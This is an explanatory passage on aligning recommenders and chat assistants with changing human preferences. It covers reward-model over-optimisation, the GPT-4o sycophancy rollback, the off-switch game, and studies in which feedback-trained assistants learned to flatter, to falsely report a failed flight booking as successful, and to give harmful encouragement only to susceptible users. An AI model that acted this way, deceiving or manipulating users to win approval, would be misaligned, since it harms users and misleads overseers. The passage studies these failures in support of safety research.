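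A real company would have to rely on the network for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the network estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-run recommender, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true total was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but the estimate for the worse recommender was about twice its true total. A company that used a fixed cut-off to approve recommenders could therefore approve a harmful one.

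### Whose preferences count?

Even if designers could perfectly predict every change in a user's preferences, they would still have to decide whether to judge the outcome by her old preferences or her new ones. For example, a user might ask her lunch assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, then ask it for a burger a month later. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health if that is easier than encouraging her to eat well. She might end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

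*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. The reward function becomes R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the state of the world. Sometimes one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Otherwise, the best policy depends on which of those reward functions someone chooses to judge by.

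In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a feed can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He values each conspiracy video at −100 before the change and +100 after it. If leaving him alone scores 0 and each video counts at the value he gives it at that moment, three videos score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Recommenders that maximise total engagement over time implicitly use this scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the average reward after the switch can be higher than the best possible average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

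A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a problem with the obvious remedy of serving the person's original wishes. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

The paper compares eight rules, and the two examples are enough to show most of what goes wrong.

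| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The feed converts the man to conspiracy theories |
| The person at the end | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | The assistant makes the poet miserable, or keeps a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
| The person as he would have been without the system | The poet again, and no help to improve on how he would have turned out anyway |
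| The person at each moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | The system can often do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | The feed shows clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the poet problem can remain |
| Every version he could become | The system can often do nothing |

Designers can't solve the problem just by making systems short-sighted, as the clickbait row shows. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the feed less tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only the next step will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A shorter horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it also stops the system from accounting for later harm.

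Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule. The system may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This allows changes that every version would welcome, such as teaching someone a language they will always be glad to know. But nothing the feed could do would be acceptable to both the conspiracy theorist and his earlier self, so it has to leave him alone.

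To judge whether a recommender's influence is acceptable, we need to know what the change is and how it came about, and we can't get that from the numbers alone. In the first example, most people would probably side with the man as he was before the feed changed him. But if the videos were of opera, which he dislikes now and would love later, many people would be happy for the feed to persist, even with exactly the same numbers.

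Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. When a friend's wishes change, people usually help in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes should count. AI systems may be able to make similarly acceptable compromises. However, the companies that build these systems often earn more by changing users than by leaving them alone, which is less often true of friends.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that every system that structures people's choices influences their preferences, and that schools and public health campaigns do so deliberately, often for good reason. They would allow some influence but limit how far and how fast a system moves people's preferences relative to a baseline. A limit on speed would at least give people time to notice a change and object. It would also slow good changes, and someone would still have to choose the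 baseline.

### How stable are preferences without a recommender?

A baseline is only useful if we know how much people change on their own. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

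When people saw the same scenario repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when almost every detail favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details favoured different patients.

This doesn't show that their preferences changed. Under the logit, someone with fixed preferences who values one option two units above another will still pick the worse one 12% of the time. Better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

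People differed widely around this average. Keswani and colleagues put 147 participants in the steadiest group, whose answers and fitted models both stayed fairly consistent. These people relied more and more on whichever detail mattered most to them. Another 153 were unsteady on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave each detail. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate that was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steadiest. In three of the four sessions the researchers trained on, the unsteady group's error rate also rose as the training data got older.

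The researchers couldn't tell why people changed. Someone who comes to rely on a single detail may have worked out what she cares about, or may just be tired of answering questions. A system should follow her later answers in the first case and her earlier ones in the second. Her choices look the same either way, much as Alice's delays could mean indifference or procrastination. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices.

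People's reasons may not reveal a settled preference either. Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while choosing. After a difficult choice, people tend to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Asking someone what she wants can therefore affect what she wants, even without a recommender.

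### Accurate recommendations that bore people

A change in taste can also make people better off, and a recommender can do harm by preventing it. The economist Samsun Knight published a model of this in 2026. He uses hip-hop as an example in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. Hip-hop began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become America's top-selling music. If an algorithm had played it to disco fans in 1978, few would have liked it at first, and the algorithm would have stopped playing it.

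In the model, people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, up to a point, and then get tired of it. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of disco starts at 6 and falls by half a point with each play. Her enjoyment of hip-hop starts at 2, rises by one point with each play until it reaches 8, and stays there for a while. After three plays of each, her enjoyment totals 16.5 points for disco and 9 for hip-hop. After ten, it totals 37.5 for disco and 59 for hip-hop. A company that measures her enjoyment accurately but ends its test after three plays will choose disco.

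The second problem in Knight's model arises even if the company keeps collecting data. If the algorithm plays only disco, it can learn to predict exactly how the listener's enjoyment will decline. But it attributes the decline to disco itself, when its own playlists caused it. Since it never plays enough hip-hop for her to acquire the taste, its data never expose this error. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

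In the model, a moderate amount of error makes listeners better off because mistaken recommendations give them fewer songs in overplayed styles and more in unfamiliar ones. Too much error makes listeners worse off because the recommendations then reflect too little of what they like. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a company could also add variety deliberately.

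Knight's work is theoretical and uses no data from subscribers. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) reports interviews in which some people did complain that recommendations had become familiar and boring after long use. Others had feeds that covered many categories and found them messy, so variety alone didn't satisfy them. A direct test would follow listeners of algorithmic and human-curated playlists for long enough to see whether they get bored sooner with the algorithmic ones.

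If Knight is right, a penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences could make the problem worse. The recommender would be penalized if a listener learned to love hip-hop, because her preferences would have moved far from where they began. The random feed is a better baseline here because it would have played her some hip-hop.

### When people's values fail in unfamiliar conditions

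So far, we have assumed that people have preferences about their new situation, even if those preferences change. Wei Dai questioned this in two December 2018 posts, listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data. Dai argues that human values probably have the same weakness, because people formed them in a narrow range of conditions. Far outside that range, their judgements may be close to random.

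In Dai's example, a species of apparently sentient creatures has evolved by accident in a game running on a very powerful computer. Most people have no settled view on whether it is wrong to switch the game off, or whether it matters if the player saves it first or an identical copy is running elsewhere. Their gut feelings come from a world without such creatures. Leaving the game on isn't necessarily the safe choice, since it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

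In the nut allergy example, the lunch assistant lacked a fact that the user could have told it. When a recommender changes what its users want, there may be no such fact yet. The user's true utility is then undefined for the options in question, so regret has no clear value, and even a perfect record of her choices today would not settle which of them to recommend.

A system that searches for whatever people like most could make this worse. It might find options that people can't resist, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, just as the lunch assistant's search for the best score found a sachet of ketchup. Dai also expects some systems to manipulate people's values on purpose. Manipulating people is easier than protecting them from it, because a manipulator can check whether the target now agrees, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

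Other researchers raised several objections in the discussion of the posts. One was that a person's values can't be wrong by her own standards, because they are those standards. On this view, if she has no preference between two alien situations, she is indifferent between them. Dai replied that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. A value that someone would hold only because a cosmic ray had hit her brain has less authority than one she learned in childhood or can defend with good reasons, and a random reaction to an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

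Another objection was that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. Human reasoning already works well in conditions very different from those it evolved in. Dai accepted that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, as they do in cults. Cults needed only human persuaders, and a capable AI system might be much more persuasive.

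One commenter argued that if people can never recognise these errors, nobody can solve the problem, and that if people can recognise them, they are already safe from them. The second claim doesn't seem to follow, because someone may recognise an addiction only after years of harm, and a group may recognise a bad argument only after acting on it.

Others thought the problem was real but less urgent than getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they expected future systems to help with it. That would work only if people's values were still in good condition by then.

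Keswani and colleagues' results slightly support Dai's view. Few of their participants had probably ever allocated a kidney, and they answered less consistently as the trade-offs became harder. But even in the hardest scenarios, they gave their usual answer about 80% of the time, which is far from random. No experiment has tested people in conditions as strange as those Dai describes.

Dale and Saad raise a related doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, one that applies under familiar conditions. Natural selection shaped some of our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. If so, an AI system that served human preferences faithfully could still cause a catastrophe. This argument assumes a standard of correctness beyond what people value, which Dai's argument doesn't strictly need.

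Dai suggested that AI systems should ultimately serve the conclusions people would reach in a safe and familiar environment, with time to think and nobody manipulating them. The systems would use real people as a guide to those conclusions, but could stop relying on those people if their values became corrupted. One researcher objected that people in a strange situation may understand it better than people who imagine it from somewhere comfortable. Another answered that the hypothetical people in the safe environment could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. They would still have to use the values they started with to decide which experiences improve judgement and which corrupt it.

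## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings

A chat assistant writes each answer itself, whereas a recommender picks from existing items. When developers train the assistant to earn better ratings, it can write answers unlike any that people rated.

### From ratings to a reward model

Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They show people two of its answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives any answer a score r. They model the choices with a two-option logit, which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley-Terry model, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then answers a new batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers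 become more likely.

Companies have to pay raters to compare responses, but users click thumbs up or thumbs down for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons companies are interested in training on these clicks, including that satisfied users come back more often and that the assistant can adapt to each person's tastes. But someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister may badly want to hear that she was, whereas a paid rater usually has no stake in the question.

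### Pooling many people's choices

A developer normally fits one reward model to all users' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when those users want different things. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families. The reward model has no information about who is choosing, so it learns to score answers higher when they leave out the grant.

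Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But each person's choice counts equally in training, however much utility is at stake. Since 80% of the choices go against mentioning the grant, the reward model scores the answer that mentions it log(4) ≈ 1.4 lower.

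With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which answers people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Suppose the assistant can give a blunt, a gentle or a vague reply to someone with a poor business plan. Sixty per cent of people prefer blunt to gentle and gentle to vague. The other 40% prefer gentle to vague and vague to blunt. The blunt reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The gentle reply beats the blunt one 40% of the time and the vague one every time, which averages 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks the gentle reply first. With the same preferences but no vague replies, it would have ranked the blunt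 one first.

This also gives people a reason to misreport what they like. If the majority claimed to prefer the vague reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's count would fall to 0.4 and the blunt reply would win.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

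OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's published principles, and are liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

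Several changes to a training signal can together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if no single change does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores the honest answer 1 point above the flattering one, and three separate changes each move the total 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points and will become more common as training continues. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed this.

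OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

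The trial was a poor check on the reward signal because it relied partly on the same measure. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users click thumbs up on flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. The testers who thought something was wrong were the only part of the process that didn't depend on users' approval or on a test written in advance.

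A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had first explained that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In its second account, OpenAI added that it would change how it approves releases by testing for sycophancy, treating problems of personality or honesty as grounds to stop a release, and acting on testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers.

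The changes to approval address the failure more directly than the promise about satisfaction does. An assistant that maximises satisfaction over months has more opportunity to change what satisfies its users, as the conspiracy-theory feed did. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong.

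### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already tested what happens when nothing counterbalances users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. They started with Meta's small, safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. Their method used the ratings directly, without a separate reward model.

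Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the assistant learned to give it. In another, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea anyway. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when users were considering something harmful.

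These simulated users all rewarded bad answers, but not all real users would. The researchers therefore repeated the first scenario with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The assistant learned to identify the susceptible users from the information it had about each user, and gave harmful answers only to them.

Suppose 98% of users like good advice, 2% like harmful encouragement, and every user gives 1 point for the answer they like and −1 for the other. Giving everyone good advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −0.96. Giving each group the answer it likes scores 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but an algorithm that maximises the average will treat the groups differently if it can find a way to do so. Tailoring answers to paid raters is harder, since the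 conversation usually contains no information about who will judge it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. With this filtering, the assistant in the booking scenario stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

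The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the models still gave harmful advice.

These results don't show how many real people would reward such answers, because all the users were simulated. The susceptible users' descriptions also implied that they were gullible, although the researchers report that the assistant could still target them without that hint. The same kind of harm emerged in another developer's models, Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn through training to identify a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, if such a group exists.

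### How real users rate harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such users in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. They measured what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, or if the assistant takes over personal decisions, for example by writing every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

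Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds.

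In conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, ratings were well below average if users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, but above average if they had come to believe something false and acted on it. A person who regrets a message knows that something went wrong and can click thumbs down. Someone who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy has no reason to do that, and may be grateful to the assistant for seeming to uncover it.

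People choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may not be typical. The comparison also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, a company that trained on these ratings alone would reward many conversations it should discourage.

Most developers don't train on raw clicks alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used in Anthropic-style training, which favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The reward model therefore did better than the raw clicks would suggest, but it gave little protection. The classifier that judged the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

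Later figures from Anthropic also show that sycophancy varies by subject. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, reported sycophancy in 9% of such conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Experiments with flattering assistants

Experiments can show whether flattery itself changes how people behave and how they rate the assistant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but eleven leading AI models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

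Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that had been instructed either to affirm what they had done or to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, those who got the affirming version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Across all three experiments, people rated the affirming answers between 9% and 15% higher in quality.

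The comparison was with a disapproving assistant, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer flattery to a balanced answer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

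In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but a rating at the end of a chat couldn't capture it, because it concerns the user's interactions with other people.

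Other results are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI model. The model offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted with the model than if they had not. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

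Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount some of the flattery and still learn from the facts. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, its advice brought people together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. So people may want some agreement, but only up to a point.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit. They gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people use the resulting assistants to discuss politics or improve an email. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each assistant to accept a wrong answer:

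| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering ones |
| Told to agree and flatter strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from the uninstructed one |

Users marked down the most reliable assistant, but extra flattery didn't raise their ratings. They also gave similar ratings to an assistant that was right 60% of the time under pressure and one that was right 9% of the time.

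These experiments point to two errors that need different remedies. A reward model that keeps giving higher scores to more flattering answers mispredicts what users like, and a developer can discover this by collecting new ratings. But Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. New ratings would not reveal this effect, because they would only confirm that participants liked those answers.

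### Over-optimisation

Even if ratings were a perfect guide to what people want, a reward model fitted to a limited number of them would contain errors. Training pushes the assistant toward answers that score highly, including some that do so by mistake, and the assistant exploits these mistakes more as training continues.

Researchers usually measure how far training has gone by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For each answer the trained model writes, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely training has made that answer, then average over answers. If every answer it writes is ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

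Gao and colleagues charted the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have been expensive, so a large reward model stood in for them. Its scores, the gold reward, counted as the truth. They fitted smaller proxy models to its choices and trained language models to maximise the proxies' scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

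R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on how much data it learned from. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), so the whole gain has gone once the KL divergence is e² = 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants are. A larger language model gained less from the training and over-optimised about as much.

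Some later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The peak's position must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore examines how much KL divergence a developer should allow for a given number of comparisons.

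### One bad answer in ten thousand

A user shows an assistant her plan to leave her job and open a café. Before training, 10% of the assistant's answers are careful reviews of the plan, with a true utility of 1. Nearly all the others are bland, with a utility of 0. One in 10,000 tells her she is a genius and should invest all her savings tomorrow, and this answer has a utility of −5. The reward model scores the reviews and the bland answers correctly, but it gives the "genius" answer a 3 because warm answers usually won the comparisons it was trained on, and hardly any of those answers were like this one.

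The developer trains the assistant with a penalty of strength λ on the KL divergence. As in the earlier example of a rare answer, this training multiplies each starting probability by an exponential function of the score, here exp(r/λ), and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Penalty λ | KL divergence | "Genius" answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
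| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 2.3 | 22% | 1.19 | −0.55 |
| 1/4 | 6.5 | 72% | 2.40 | −3.35 |

At first, training mostly replaces bland answers with careful reviews, and the user benefits. Then the "genius" answers come to dominate. The learned reward more than doubles between the third and fourth rows, so a developer who tracked only that number would mistake the most harmful change for the biggest improvement so far.

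Testing the reward model on the original answers would not reveal the problem either, because the model is wrong by 8 points on only one answer in 10,000, for an average error of 0.0008. Yet with no penalty, the assistant would always give the "genius" answer, and the regret would be 1 − (−5) = 6.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove that however small a reward model's average error on the training data is, there are realistic data distributions for which a model that accurate can still lead to high regret. A reward model with an average error of ε can have an error as large as ε/p on an answer that appears with probability p, so its errors on rare answers can be large. They show that similar problems persist when the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

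They also prove that, for any one distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. In the café example, an average error below 0.0001 would limit the error on the "genius" answer to 1 point. Its score would then be at most −4, and the assistant would never prefer it to a careful review. But a language model can write an enormous number of different answers, most of them far rarer than one in 10,000, so the guarantee would require an unattainably low average error.

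### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. In the table, a penalty of strength 1/2 leaves the user better off than no training would, but one of strength 1/3 leaves her worse off. The developer cannot tell from the learned reward how weak the penalty can be before training harms her. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so stopping the training early would have done about as well.

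The penalty also depends on the average divergence across users. Suppose an assistant behaves as before with 98% of users, but its behaviour with the other 2% has a KL divergence of 5 from its old behaviour. The average is 0.1, about the same as with the mildest training in the table. A penalty that permits useful changes for everyone could therefore also permit the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

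Keeping an assistant close to its starting model protects only against answers that were rare in that model. The models that sided with half of the Reddit posters were already sycophantic, so a developer who started from one of them and kept the assistant close to it would preserve the sycophancy.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can fit several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each answer the lowest of their scores, much as the Lavaland robot planned for the worst case. If five models score the "genius" answer at 3, 1, −2, 0 and −4, it gets −4, so training discourages it. This works only if the models disagree where they have little data. Five models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to reward warmth, and then even the lowest score will be too high.

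Siththaranjan and colleagues get a similar warning from a single reward model by training it to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The training data were comparisons in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others judged how harmless. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training, work by making these two aims conflict. An answer that complies with such a prompt looks good to the first group and bad to the second, so the model predicts a wide range of scores for it. When the researchers penalised wide ranges, the model ranked the jailbroken answer first far less often.

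This method detects disagreement among raters. If most raters liked the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the method would be less useful against it, because the predicted range would be narrow and the score high.

### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as an alternative to maximising. The system starts with a distribution of actions that its designers have reason to trust, such as the original assistant's answers. It ranks the actions by learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

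With q = 10% in the café example, the top tenth contains all of the "genius" answers, and the rest of it is careful reviews. The assistant gives the "genius" answer one time in 1,000 and a careful review the rest of the time, for a true reward of 0.999 − 0.005 = 0.99. Its KL divergence from the original assistant is log(10) = 2.3. The penalised assistant in the fourth row of the table has the same KL divergence but a true reward of −0.55. It is about 2,200 times as likely as the original assistant to give the "genius" answer, compared with 10 times for the quantilising assistant.

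Quantilisation limits expected harm because it makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution, however wrong the learned reward is. The developer still has to choose q, and at one in 10,000 the assistant would give only "genius" answers.

Developers use best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was without the selection. Sharma and colleagues found that their reward model hardly changed the rate of disempowering replies, but they chose the best of at most 32 answers. Full reinforcement learning can optimize much more strongly for the same scores, which is one reason to interpret their finding cautiously.

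Quantilisation gives up some benefit in return for its guarantee. If only one answer in a million is brilliant, an assistant with q = 10% will give a brilliant answer only ten times in a million. The guarantee also weakens over a long conversation. If the assistant quantilises each message separately with the same q, a particular sequence of ten messages can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so a gradual slide into encouraging a delusion may no longer be rare.

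Most importantly, the starting distribution must be trustworthy. Suppose an assistant already sides with half of the people who were in the wrong, and a developer quantilises its answers using a reward model fitted to users' ratings. With q = 10%, quantilising guarantees that the assistant will side with such people at most ten times as often, which rules out nothing because ten times 50% is more than 100%. If users give their highest ratings to answers that side with people in the wrong, the top tenth may consist entirely of those answers.

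## Assistants that stay uncertain and ask

The KL penalty and quantilisation limit how far an assistant can optimise a reward model that developers have already fitted. An assistant could instead keep learning what the user wants while it works, and check with her before doing anything it is unsure about.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes assistance as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities whenever the person acts, including while it is helping her. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

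In ordinary IRL, the robot assumes that the person acts as she would if it weren't there. In an assistance game, she may do better by teaching it what she values. Suppose she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. From that choice, the robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and it would probably make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

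The robot's probabilities contain everything it needs from the past, but computing the best behaviour is still hard. Most earlier experiments allowed about ten possible reward functions or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. The original game assumes that the person's reward function never changes, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version in which her preferences can change between rounds.

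### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same group used a very small assistance game to work out when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision.

Suppose an assistant could move a user to an earlier flight. The change is worth 10 to her if it suits her and −50 if it makes her miss something important. The assistant estimates a 10% chance of harm.

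| What the assistant does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Changes the flight | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Proposes the change and lets her veto it | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

The veto adds 5 because she would stop only the harmful changes. If the person always decides correctly and asking is free, the gain over the assistant's best choice without her is

gain = min{P(good) × average benefit, P(bad) × average harm}.

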